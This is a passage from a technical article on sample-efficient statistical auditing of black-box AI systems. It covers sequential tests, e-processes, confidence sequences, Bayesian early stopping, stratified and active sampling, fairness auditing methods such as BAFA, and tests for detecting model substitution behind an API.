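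Arviv and colleagues say that a user can stop for any reason and keep the guarantee. With Pocock's correction, this is true only at the planned looks. The auditor also has to fix the number of looks beforehand, the observations have to be independent, and the test statistic has to be roughly normal. The statistic is not roughly normal for an assistant with two or three failures, so its auditor needs a method based on exact probabilities.

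### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published such a method in 1945 for inspecting manufactured goods. His sequential probability ratio test compares two failure rates and updates a score after every answer. An auditor might want to decide between a failure rate of 1%, which is acceptable, and 3%, which is not, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

The score starts at zero. A failure is three times as likely at a 3% failure rate as at 1%, so each failure adds ln 3, or 1.10. An acceptable answer is slightly less likely at 3%, so each one adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204. The auditor fails the assistant when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, passes it at −2.94, and otherwise sends another query.

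Each acceptable answer adds 0.0204 toward the 2.94 needed to pass, so an assistant can pass with 145 acceptable answers in a row. Each failure raises the number of queries needed to pass by about 55. The assistant fails the audit if at least three of its first 20 answers are failures.

Wald also derived approximate formulas for how often a system passes and how long the test takes on average.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average queries |
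|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 150 |
| 0.5% | 99.7% | 200 |
| 1% | 95% | 290 |
| 1.5% | 73% | 380 |
| 2% | 38% | 370 |
| 3% | 5% | 200 |

A fixed-size test with the same two error rates takes about 490 queries, by the normal approximation. Wald's test at 3% takes an average closer to 230, because his formula assumes that the score lands exactly on the boundary, and the last failure usually pushes it past the boundary. That is still about half as many queries as the fixed-size test. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample size at either of the two failure rates being compared.

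The test's guarantee doesn't cover an assistant with a failure rate between 1% and 3%. At about 1.8%, failures and acceptable answers cancel out on average, so the score has no tendency to move either way. The assistant then passes about half the time, and an audit takes nearly 400 queries on average. A particular audit could take many more, because the test has no maximum length. An auditor who can only make a limited number of queries can stop at that limit and report an inconclusive result. This can't increase the risk of a false pass, as long as the auditor doesn't pass the assistant on a score that falls short of the boundary.

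Passing this test also doesn't satisfy the assistant's customer, because the test treats a 1% failure rate as acceptable and guards only against a rate of 3%. After 145 acceptable answers, the ordinary 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 2%. To certify a failure rate below 1%, the auditor has to make 1% the unacceptable rate and choose a lower acceptable rate.

In the earlier example, where an assistant with a 0.5% failure rate should pass at least 80% of the time, the fixed plan takes 1,941 queries. A version of Wald's test that keeps the risk of a false pass to at most 5% takes about 1,450 queries on average if the true failure rate is 0.5%, and about 820 if it is 1%. To pass this test, the assistant needs at least 595 acceptable answers, about twice as many as under the zero-failure rule, because the auditor has to allow for occasional failures by an assistant with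 a 0.5% failure rate.

### Betting against the pass mark

Wald's score is one example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever the auditor decides to stop. An e-process works like a betting game. The auditor starts with one unit of money and, before each query, bets that the assistant's failure rate is below 1%. The auditor's money can never go below zero, and the game is fair if the true rate is exactly 1%. A large gain is therefore evidence that the rate is lower.

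Let X be 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable answer. The auditor's wealth W changes after each answer according to

new W = old W × [1 + λ(0.01 − X)],

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.909, an acceptable answer multiplies the wealth by 1.00909 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. These are the probabilities of each answer at a failure rate of 0.1% divided by those at 1%, so the auditor is betting on 0.1%. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

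0.99 × 1.00909 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

and if the true rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

The auditor certifies the assistant if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 at 95% confidence. If the assistant is at or above the pass mark, this happens with probability at most α by Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. To see why, suppose the probability were 10%. The auditor could stop playing on reaching 20 and would leave with at least 0.1 × 20 = 2 units on average. That is twice the starting stake, which is impossible in a game that is at best fair. The bound covers every moment at which the wealth might reach 20, so the auditor can check after each answer and stop for any reason.

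The zero-failure rule is a special case in which the auditor bets all their wealth on every answer being acceptable. Each acceptable answer multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, and a single failure reduces it to zero. After 299 acceptable answers, the wealth is 20.2. No fair bet can make the wealth grow faster, so an auditor using an e-process needs at least 299 queries to certify the assistant at 95% confidence.

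Betting on 0.1% is slightly slower, but the auditor can recover from a failure. The next table compares this bet with the fixed plans. A fixed plan is valid only if the auditor chooses it in advance, which the bet doesn't require because all the rows apply at once.

| Failures so far | Queries to pass, fixed plan | Queries to pass, betting on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
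| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,609 |

An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass after 332 queries about 72% of the time, and would need about 445 queries on average. It would be certain to pass eventually, because the bet's wealth tends to grow at that failure rate. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% meets the requirement but might never pass this audit, because the bet loses wealth in the long run whenever the true rate is above about 0.39%.

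The auditor can adjust the bet during the audit, as long as each bet is fixed before the next answer arrives. After a few failures, for example, the auditor might switch from betting on 0.1% to 0.5%. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, bets that adapted to earlier answers generally detected problems more often than fixed bets. Auditors can also use e-processes to check whether an API still serves the advertised model.

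### Confidence sequences

An auditor who wants to estimate the failure rate can play the same game against every possible rate at once, with one pot of money for the claim that the rate is 1%, another for 1.1%, and so on. When a pot reaches 20, the auditor rules out that rate. The rates that remain after each answer form an interval, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. There is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size, fixed in advance.

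The extra protection makes the intervals wider. With a large sample, an ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. A standard confidence sequence, the normal mixture that Herbert Robbins introduced around 1970, extends at least 3.03 standard errors. The auditor can choose the sample size at which it reaches this minimum, but at ten times that size it extends about 3.25. To match the width of an ordinary interval, an audit needs at least 2.4 times as many queries. Measuring a failure rate near 50% to within ±2 points would take about 5,760 queries instead of 2,401.

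This is a large overhead for an auditor who knows in advance what precision the customer needs. It is more worthwhile when the auditor can stop as soon as the interval lies entirely on one side of the pass mark, because the audit of a system far from the mark can then finish long before a fixed plan would.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to narrow the intervals faster when an auditor measures a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They use older models' answers to predict which questions the new model will get right. Bad predictions make the interval shrink more slowly but don't invalidate it, as long as the auditor gives every question some chance of being asked.

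Hsu and Shekhar tested the method on simulated models and 500 questions, stopping when the interval was between 5 and 15 points wide. No way of choosing questions was best in every test, and picking them at random was often competitive. The results don't support a general figure for how many queries the method saves, and Hsu and Shekhar describe the paper as preliminary. They warn that the version they ran isn't guaranteed to keep its confidence level, because it checks only a few hundred possible accuracies rather than all of them. The accuracy they estimate applies only to those 500 questions.

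### When the auditor chooses each test after seeing the last

Some auditors search for failures instead of sampling at random. They try a few prompts, then send more on any topic the system struggles with. Zhou and colleagues report that developers often test systems this way with only 10 to 50 cases. Like red teaming, this kind of audit can't measure how often the system fails overall, so it can't certify that the assistant's failure rate is below 1%.

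An audit can show whether the system has a weak spot, which Zhou and colleagues define as a group of prompts on which the average score is below a required level. The group must make up a minimum share of the prompt distribution, which they set at 5%. They run two betting games, one against the hypothesis that there are no weak spots and the other against the hypothesis that the auditor's search will have found one by query number m and will keep sampling from it.

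The system fails this audit if the wealth in the game against the model's hypothesis reaches 20, and passes if the wealth in the game against the auditor's hypothesis reaches 20. The auditor doesn't have to divide the 5% error between the two games, as with the pass and fail limits of a three-way verdict.

Zhou and colleagues call m the auditor's budget, meaning the query at which the auditor can begin to collect evidence for a pass. The auditor can send more than m queries. A search that has found nothing after 30 queries might still find a weak spot at query 35, so with m = 40 the first 39 answers can't count against the auditor's hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test has at most a 5% chance of correctly passing a system before query m, which is no higher than its permitted error rate. A system can fail earlier, because the game against the model's hypothesis starts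 with the first query.

One experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a model that was worse at chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%. In the most severe case, the model's accuracy on chemistry questions was between 25% and 40%. An auditor who already knew the problem was in chemistry could confirm it with as few as 15 to 25 observations, but auditors who had to find the problem themselves needed more.

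They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 were below the required 83%. Without being told which categories were weak, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on them.

These small samples are enough because failures are common within the weak group. Among prompts where the system is wrong more than half the time, a few errors quickly multiply the auditor's wealth.

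A pass is harder to interpret than a fail. In the science experiment, auditors with a fixed plan often missed the chemistry problem and passed the faulty model. These passes were statistically valid for the search the auditors ran, but they would show that the model had no weak spots only if that search would eventually find one if it existed.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites for such a search as m grows without limit. Some simple strategies qualify, such as sampling at random while learning to predict where the system fails. But their main simulations used m = 40, and a strategy that would eventually find every weak spot may still miss one in its first 40 queries. Even a search that meets all the conditions gives no evidence about problems in groups of prompts below the 5% minimum. If the auditor generates the prompts instead of drawing them from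 real use, the conclusion applies to the generated prompts.

### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian auditor seems to avoid the problem of repeated looks. The updated probability that the assistant meets the requirement depends only on the prior distribution and the answers, so it is the same whether the auditor planned to stop after 500 queries or made an unplanned decision to stop there. Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle.

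The principle gives a guarantee if the prior is right. Suppose the assistants submitted for audit have failure rates that follow the auditor's prior, and the auditor certifies each one as soon as the probability that it meets the requirement reaches 95%. Then at least 95% of the certificates will be true in the long run, no matter how often the auditor checks the results.

Suppose an auditor passes an assistant once the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 1% reaches 95%. This rule does not limit the chance of passing a particular bad assistant to 5%. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the auditor needs one query fewer than in each fixed plan: 298 with no failures, 472 with one, 627 with two, and so on. An auditor who checks after every answer therefore uses all the fixed plans in turn, and an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 12% chance of passing by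 query 912. If the audit continues indefinitely, that assistant is certain to pass eventually. The customer asked for a limit that holds for every assistant that should fail, including one with a failure rate of exactly 1%, which a Bayesian would consider very unlikely under this prior.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops evaluations of language models early. It estimates the success rate with a hierarchical model, which allows some prompts to be harder than others, and calculates a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, set at 97% by default. It stops when the interval is narrower than the auditor's tolerance or when more data no longer narrows it much.

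Pilditch ran nine evaluations of about 2,000 answers each and recorded where the program would have stopped with a tolerance of 5 points. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the answers. Where answers were scored only as right or wrong, as the assistant's were, it would have skipped between 59% and 84%. The early estimates differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

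Each evaluation sent each of about 200 prompts ten times, so many of the skipped answers were repeats, which may have carried little new information. Pilditch notes that evaluations with fewer prompts or repeats would save less. The early estimates were also compared with the full run on the same prompts, and the full run has its own sampling error.

The program assumes that the prompts within each group are exchangeable (their order carries no information) and arrive in random order. If the easy prompts came first, it could stop before reaching the hard ones. The evaluation software it works with can shuffle the prompts, but the auditor has to turn shuffling on.

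Pilditch states that the program guarantees the interval's width but not its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. In simulations with known success rates, only about 80% of intervals with a stated level of 94% contained the true rate. These simulations used fixed sample sizes, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall.

An audit that stops early can overestimate a low success rate. In another simulation, the true rate was 0.65%, but the program stopped after 120 answers with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times too high. A safeguard that multiplies the interval width by five when the estimate is low delayed stopping until 910 answers, when the estimate was 0.8%. That test applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, but the default setting applies it only below 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it.

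The safeguard also does nothing when the success rate is near 100%, because Pilditch designed it to catch rare successes at difficult tasks. For it to apply, an auditor of the assistant would have to record prohibited answers as the "successes". The tolerance would also have to be much tighter than 5 points, since an interval that wide can't fit between 0 and 1%.

An auditor can use prior knowledge to choose the bets and still keep the 5% limit on false passes. If the assistant's failure rate is probably either 0.1% or 0.5%, the auditor can put half the starting money on each. The combined wealth is still an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies, and the assistant passes after 387 acceptable answers in a row instead of 332. If the prior is wrong, the audit takes longer, but the probability of a false pass stays at or below 5%.

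## Choosing queries that narrow the estimate fastest

An auditor who draws prompts at random spends most of the query budget on prompts that the assistant is almost certain to answer acceptably. Sending more queries where failures are likely can give a more precise estimate for the same budget, provided the auditor corrects for the uneven sampling. Methods that use earlier answers to choose the next query can save many more queries, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about the audited model that an outsider usually can't check.

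### Stratified and importance sampling

Suppose 10% of the prompts in the stated distribution are sensitive, meaning that they touch on subjects such as fraud or weapons. The assistant gives a prohibited answer to 4.1% of the sensitive prompts and 0.1% of the ordinary ones, so its overall failure rate is

0.1 × 4.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.5%.

In stratified sampling, the auditor samples each of these groups (strata) separately and combines the two observed failure rates with the weights 0.1 and 0.9. With n₁ sensitive and n₂ ordinary prompts, the variance of the combined estimate is

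0.1² p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + 0.9² p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂.

The table shows how 1,000 queries perform when the auditor divides them in different ways.

| Plan | Sensitive prompts | Ordinary prompts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | about 900 | 0.223 |
| In proportion to size | 100 | 900 | 0.220 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 0.155 |
| Best split | 411 | 589 | 0.153 |
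| Mostly sensitive | 900 | 100 | 0.292 |

Proportional sampling hardly helps, but an even split is as precise as about 2,070 random queries. The best split allocates queries in proportion to each stratum's size times the standard deviation of its scores. The auditor doesn't know those standard deviations in advance, but a rough guess is enough, since the even split is almost as precise as the best one. Sending 900 sensitive prompts is worse than sampling at random because only 100 answers then represent 90% of the distribution.

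Importance sampling extends the idea from strata to single prompts. The auditor chooses the probability of drawing each prompt, then weights the prompt's score by the ratio of its probability under the stated distribution to the chosen probability. If sensitive prompts make up 10% of the stated distribution but half of the audit's queries, a failure on a sensitive prompt has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a failure on an ordinary one has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is correct in the long run even if the auditor chose the probabilities badly, as long as every prompt that could fail has some chance of being drawn.

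The weights have to be right, however. Without weights, the auditor in this example would report a failure rate of about 2.1%, four times the true rate. Wrong weights can also cause a false pass. Suppose another assistant fails on 12% of sensitive prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, which makes its true failure rate 1.29%. If the auditor believes that sensitive prompts make up 5% of the distribution instead of 10%, the estimate settles at about 0.70%, and more queries only narrow the margin of error around that wrong figure.

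An auditor who has the customer's logs can estimate the share of sensitive prompts without querying the assistant. Sorting 10,000 logged prompts would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which adds only about 0.012 points of error to the first assistant's estimated failure rate. Prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks are much harder to weight, because nobody knows how often customers send them.

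Hartmann and colleagues tried power sampling in their fairness audits. This method is more likely to select texts whose scores are near the middle of the scale. They warn that it can concentrate queries in a narrow region and bias the selection, and the estimator they describe has no weights to correct for this. Power sampling needed more queries than proportional stratified sampling in all four of their comparisons, for example 8,436 instead of 5,956.

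Sampling the strata out of proportion to their share of all prompts also increases the number of queries the zero-failure rule needs. If the auditor splits queries evenly between ordinary and sensitive prompts, they have to allow for an assistant that fails on 1.11% of ordinary prompts and no sensitive ones, for an overall failure rate of 1%. Ruling this out takes 269 acceptable answers to ordinary prompts, or 538 queries in total instead of 299. No other split can bring the total below 299, because an assistant that fails on 1% of the prompts in each stratum passes n queries without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, however the auditor divides them.

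### Keeping every model that fits the answers

Stratified sampling uses knowledge about the prompts. An auditor who also knows what kind of model is under audit can sometimes use far fewer queries. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose credit score is above a secret cutoff, and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. If the auditor always submits an applicant whose score is in the middle of the remaining range, each answer rules out half of the remaining cutoffs, and only one is left after ten queries. The auditor can then apply that cutoff to a list of real applicants and calculate the approval rates for men and women with no sampling error. With random queries, it could take about 9,600 queries to measure the difference between the two rates to within ±2 percentage points.

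Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, turned this into a general method for estimating the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The auditor starts with a class of candidate models, queries inputs on which they disagree, and discards any candidate that contradicts an answer. The auditor stops when the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining candidates differ by at most 2d, and reports the midpoint, which is within d of the true gap.

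The number of queries this takes in the worst case follows from a recursion. Let V be the set of remaining candidates. Cost(V) is 0 if their gaps already lie within 2d of one another. Otherwise,

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ maxᵧ Cost(V after answer y to input x).

The auditor picks the input that minimises the number of queries still needed in the worst case. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic procedure can guarantee the tolerance with fewer queries. Even approximating this worst-case number is computationally intractable in general, so they also give a faster randomised procedure. It guesses a model, then searches the candidate models that agree with the guess on the chosen inputs for those with the largest and smallest gaps. It adds inputs until those two gaps are close enough, then queries the audited model on the chosen inputs. If any answer contradicts the guess, it makes a new guess and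 continues.

The guarantee requires the candidate class to contain the audited model. If the lender secretly demands 40 extra points from women, an auditor who submits only men's applications will find the men's cutoff and calculate the wrong gap. The interval will still have zero width because only one candidate remains, and none of the answers will contradict that candidate. The method also assumes that the auditor knows the population of applicants and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

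If these assumptions hold, the audit also limits how much the company can change the gap by replacing its model afterward. Any replacement from the candidate class that gives the same answers to the audit's queries must still have a gap within d of the reported one. Yan and Zhang call this manipulation-proofness. Random sampling doesn't provide it. In one of their examples, a random sample covers half of a group and estimates the gap accurately, but the company can later change its decisions for the other half and move the gap by as much as 50 percentage points.

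The reduction in queries depends on how rich the candidate class is. A standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The cutoff rules have a VC dimension of 1. Yan and Zhang prove that when the VC dimension is much larger than 1/d², there are populations and models for which no method can do substantially better than random sampling. At a tolerance of ±0.02, 1/d² is 2,500. A class rich enough to contain a modern language model almost certainly has a VC dimension far above 2,500, so the theory does not guarantee any reduction for the assistant.

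### Measuring the property without identifying the model

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, object that an auditor of an API usually doesn't know the model's class. Their method doesn't need this information. It treats a decision based on yes-or-no features as a weighted sum of simple patterns, one for each subset S of the features. Each pattern depends only on whether the number of "no" features in S is even or odd. The coefficient c(S) measures how strongly the decision follows the pattern for S, and the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1.

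Suppose each feature flips independently with probability t. If the features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, the probability that the decision changes is

½[1 − Σ (1 − 2t)^|S| c(S)²],

where |S| is the number of features in the subset. A decision that depends on one feature has a single coefficient of 1, and the formula correctly gives t. (Ajarra and colleagues equate the sum itself with the probability of a change. That can't be right, because the sum is 1 when nothing flips.)

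There are too many coefficients to measure separately, so the auditor estimates the combined weight of a large set of them, discards the set if the weight is below a threshold, and otherwise splits it in two and repeats. In theory, this takes on the order of 1/d queries to estimate robustness, meaning how often small changes to the input alter the decision. Estimating the gap between two groups still takes on the order of 1/d² queries, as with random sampling.

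In the experiments, the Fourier method measured the gap between groups more accurately than random sampling for all nine combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset about criminal defendants, it cut the average error for a simple model from 0.077 to 0.006. The robustness results are harder to trust. With 1,000 samples, the reported error reached 0.333 for random sampling, compared with 0.078 for the Fourier method. Sampling noise can't explain an error that large, since even 500 independent comparisons estimate a probability with a standard error of at most 0.022.

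More recently, Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, returned to a known class of models but tried to learn only how the model treats members of different groups relative to one another. Their bound on the number of queries is at most of the order of

(D + ln(4/α))/d,

where D measures the richness of the possible comparisons. At ±0.02, this grows more slowly than 1/d² only if D is below about 50, ignoring constants. They also give a version for a company that falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, which works if each answer has less than a 50% chance of being falsified.

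These methods suit models that make decisions from a table of features. The assistant takes free text as input, and its possible behaviour doesn't belong to any small class an auditor could write down.

### BAFA

Hartmann and colleagues adapted Yan and Zhang's approach to language models that score text. Their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), replaces the candidate class with surrogates, small language models that the auditor trains to imitate the audited model's scores. The surrogates are versions of BERT, a model with about 110 million parameters. The auditor needs a large pool of texts, each with a known correct label and demographic group.

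1. The auditor sends a seed set with one text for each combination of group and label, and records the scores.
2. The auditor trains two surrogates. Both must match every recorded score to within the consistency tolerance λ, which is 0.01. If the audited model gave a comment 0.70, each surrogate has to give it between 0.69 and 0.71. Within that limit, one surrogate makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
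3. The two gaps form an interval. If half its width is at most the target tolerance d, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, the auditor finds the texts on which the two surrogates' scores differ most, sends the top 16 to the audited model and returns to step 2. An adjustment discourages the selection from drifting too far from the pool's mix of groups and labels.

The consistency tolerance λ applies to the score of a single text, while the tolerance d applies to the gap across the whole pool. Reducing λ doesn't make the final estimate accurate to within λ, because many surrogates can match the recorded scores and still score the remaining texts differently.

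The first case study used news-site comments from the CivilComments dataset. Hartmann and colleagues trained the audited model, a relative of BERT, on data in which they had deliberately corrupted the labels for one group. This produced a gap of about 0.14 in how well the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones. The second was the biography audit of GPT-4.1-mini, with a gap between men and women of about 0.02 to 0.045 in how well the scores picked out professors. The next table shows how many queries each method took before its average error over 20 runs fell below the tolerance.

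| Method | Comments, ±0.02 | Comments, ±0.05 | Biographies, ±0.02 | Biographies, ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| Surrogates, but stratified queries | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 1,204 | 356 | 772 | 100 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |

The main result is a drop from 5,956 queries with stratified sampling to 144, a factor of 41. That factor is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The stratified sampling was also proportional, a method that saved almost nothing in the assistant's example.

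The second row separates the effect of the surrogates from the effect of choosing queries. On the comments, using surrogates with ordinary stratified queries cuts the number of queries from 5,956 to 457, a factor of 13. Choosing texts where the surrogates disagree saves another factor of about 3. On the biographies, the two factors are 3.4 and 1.5. Most of the saving comes from using surrogates to estimate the gap, probably because this method can use the known labels of thousands of texts that the auditor never sends.

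At ±0.05, BAFA's advantage on the biographies mostly disappears. It needs 148 queries, compared with 212 for stratified sampling and only 100 for Bayesian optimisation alone, which uses the answers so far to predict which texts will be informative, without the two surrogates. This tolerance is too loose for a useful comparison because the true gap is at most 0.045, so an auditor could report a gap of zero without sending any queries and still be within 0.05 of the truth.

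BAFA also starts slowly when the surrogates are a poor match for the audited model. After 100 queries on the biographies, its average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling. By 250, BAFA's error had fallen to 0.022 and stratified sampling's to 0.043. After 1,000 queries, Bayesian optimisation alone was the most accurate, with an error of 0.012 compared with BAFA's 0.018.

### Whether BAFA's interval is a certificate

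Hartmann and colleagues call the interval between the two surrogates' gaps a certificate. The interval would be guaranteed to contain the true gap if the surrogate class could reproduce the audited model and training found the surrogates with the largest and smallest possible gaps. An auditor can't verify either condition. BERT may be unable to imitate GPT-4.1-mini closely enough, and a short training run can miss the extremes and produce an interval that is too narrow.

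According to the paper's appendix, the interval contained the true gap in 95.4% of rounds on the comments, where the surrogates closely resembled the audited model, but in only 33.3% on the biographies. The true gap was outside the interval by about 0.01 on average, counting rounds where it was inside as zero. That is less than the 0.02 tolerance, but it is between a fifth and a half of the gap being measured.

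The query counts in the table also don't show when a real audit would end. Hartmann and colleagues calculated them from the true error, which they knew because they had scores for the whole pool. An auditor has one run and no true gap to compare it with, so they can only use the interval's width to decide when to stop. The appendix lists the rule for stopping on that width as "not used".

Their tests of different training settings suggest that the rule would be unreliable. With ten optimisation steps per round, BAFA's final intervals averaged 0.183 wide. Half of that is about 0.09, so a typical audit with a tolerance of 0.02 would not have stopped, although the average error was only 0.025. A variant that combines the surrogates with Bayesian optimisation, run with eight steps, produced intervals that were too narrow. Their final width averaged 0.009, which implies an error of at most 0.0045,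 but the actual error averaged 0.022.

For comparison, Hartmann and colleagues derive a guarantee for random sampling. To estimate the gap to within d, with probability at least 1 − α, takes about

(8/d²) ln(4/α)

texts from each group, half of them positive examples and half negative. At ±0.02 and 95% confidence, this is about 87,600 per group, more than the entire pool of 50,000 comments. The formula is very cautious, but it illustrates how different a guaranteed tolerance is from an average error that happens to fall below 0.02 after 144 queries.

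Hartmann and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say that when the surrogates and the audited model have different architectures, the interval is a practical indicator of uncertainty without guaranteed coverage. They describe it as a kind of certificate only for the chosen metric, on the chosen texts, at one moment and under the method's assumptions. With these limits, the interval is not enough for a customer who asks for 95% confidence.

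An auditor can still use surrogates without relying on them for the guarantee. A surrogate could predict which prompts the assistant is likely to fail on, and the auditor could draw those prompts more often and apply the weights from importance sampling. A poor surrogate would then make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. BAFA's own selections can't be reweighted this way because it takes the 16 highest-ranked texts each round, so the others have no chance of being selected in that round.

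BAFA also assumes that each text has a stable score, but the same prompt to the assistant can score 0 one time and 1 the next. A surrogate that had to match each score to within 0.01 would be fitting this random variation.

### When a query carries no information

An auditor may want to classify a whole model instead of measuring a rate, for instance to find out whether a company trained it on sensitive data. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) assumes that the auditor already has a collection of models whose classes are known. The auditor sends the same queries to these models and the new one, converts the responses into numbers that represent their meaning, and classifies the new model by which known models it resembles.

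Some queries are useless for this. A question about cooking probably won't reveal whether a model was trained on political discussions. Helm and colleagues write the difference between two models' answers to a query as a sum over r directions. Each term multiplies how strongly the query probes that direction by how much the two models differ along it. They call this a discriminative factorization. Let u be the largest share of queries that carry no information about any one direction. The probability that m random queries leave even the best classifier no better than a coin toss is then at most

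r uᵐ + γ,

where γ depends on the number of known models and shrinks as the collection grows. The first term is an upper limit on the chance that all m queries miss some direction, and it falls exponentially for the same reason that 0.99ⁿ does in the zero-failure rule.

The first term falls faster when fewer of the queries are useless. With one direction, bringing it down to 2.5% takes 6 queries if half of them are useless, 36 if 90% are, and 368 if 99% are. An auditor who can remove useless queries could therefore gain more by doing so than by sending a larger random set.

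Helm and colleagues tested this on three kinds of model:

- 100 versions of a small language model, half of them trained partly on questions about politics and government.
- 100 versions of a chatbot, half with a hidden instruction to favour natural, time-tested approaches.
- 120 versions of a company assistant, some with access to restricted documents.

An auditor can estimate which queries are informative from the known models' answers, without looking at the subject of the queries. In all three tests, queries selected this way gave lower error than a random mixture, which in turn gave lower error than the rejected queries. For the company assistants, with 80 known models, the error was close to zero after ten selected queries but still above 10% after about 20 rejected ones. The selection agreed only weakly with the intended division into informative and uninformative queries, scoring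 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

More queries can't make up for too few known models. A simulation with ten directions had 1,024 possible types of model but only 100 known examples, and the chance of failure stayed near 50% however many queries the auditor sent.

The bound on failure is also a weak guarantee, because it counts a classifier that is right 51% of the time as a success. Helm and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the error approaches the lowest achievable, but it requires that different answers always be converted into different numbers. Even the lowest achievable error may be too high for a certificate. The known models must also be representative of the one under audit, so the guarantee might not apply to a company that had hidden its restricted documents in a new way.

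## How many queries it takes to check which model an API serves

To check which model an API serves, an auditor compares the API's answers with those of the reference model. The auditor tests whether the answers come from the advertised model's distribution, P, or from the mixture (1 − f)P + fR, in which a substitute model with distribution R answers a fraction f of requests. Here, a false pass means clearing an API that diverts requests, and a false fail means accusing an honest provider.

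If an API serves a different model for every query, an auditor can detect the substitution within ten queries. If it diverts only a small fraction of queries to another model, detection can take hundreds or thousands, and the number depends heavily on what kind of answer the auditor asks for.

### Comparing long answers

An auditor who doesn't know how the two distributions might differ can't practically compare the probabilities of whole texts, because there are far too many. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, which allows about 10²⁵⁵ answers of 50 tokens. Most of these are nonsense, but an auditor rarely sees even a plausible one twice. Suppose a model chose evenly among 1,000 answers to each of 25 prompts, and the auditor sampled ten answers per prompt. Each prompt would give 45 pairs of answers, so the auditor would expect only about one matching pair across all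 25 prompts, too few for a test that counts exact matches.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, got around this by measuring how similar two answers are. They take equal numbers of answers from the API and the reference model, and for each pair of answers to the same prompt they count the positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is

average within the reference answers + average within the API's answers − 2 × average between the two sets.

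For example, two reference answers might agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two API answers also at 12, but a reference answer and an API answer at only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor draws many pairs of samples from the reference model alone, or repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets.

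Gao and colleagues simulated providers that watermarked a model's output or quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. With 250 queries (ten answers to each of 25 prompts) and false fails limited to 5%, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case, leaving about a 23% chance of a false pass. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test could always tell two models apart unless both were Llama models. It distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version only 75% of the time.

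In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on nine providers' 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. They flagged 11 of the endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Those models are now old, so the survey is weak evidence about today's providers.

An auditor who has the reference model's weights can learn more from each API query. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 different prompts to the API once each and run the reference model 100 times on every prompt.

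1. For each token in an answer, the auditor finds its position in the reference model's ranking of likely next tokens. The average logarithm of these positions is the answer's score.
2. The auditor finds where the API's score falls among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt.
3. If the API serves the reference model, that rank is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are.

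This test takes 100 queries to the API and 10,000 reference answers, and it works only for models whose weights the auditor can run. But the auditor never has to repeat a prompt and can use ordinary user questions, which a dishonest provider can't easily recognise as an audit.

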